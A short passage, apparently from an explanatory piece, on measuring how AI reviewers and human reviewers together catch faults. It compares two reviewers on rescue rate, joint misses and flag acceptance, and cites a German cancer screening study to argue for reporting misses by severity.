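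| Whole pipeline's recall | 76% | 82% |
| Rescue rate | 40% | 80% |
| Joint misses | 18 | 6 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Correct flags accepted, on faults the person missed | 6 of 12 | 12 of 24 |

An organisation should report joint misses by severity, because a single total counts a spelling mistake and an exposed invoice equally. In the German screening study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a relatively slow-growing type, while four of the 13 that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The organisation should also give confidence intervals for the rescue rate and joint misses, and describe how it looked for missed faults, because one that never checks its approvals could report no joint misses.

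Publishing acceptance separately shows what to improve. With A, 24 faults get through, and 18 of them are joint misses. Catching these would take a better reviewer or a different kind of check. With B, 18 get through, and B flagged 12 of those but people dismissed them, so clearer explanations could prevent more of them than a more sensitive reviewer would.
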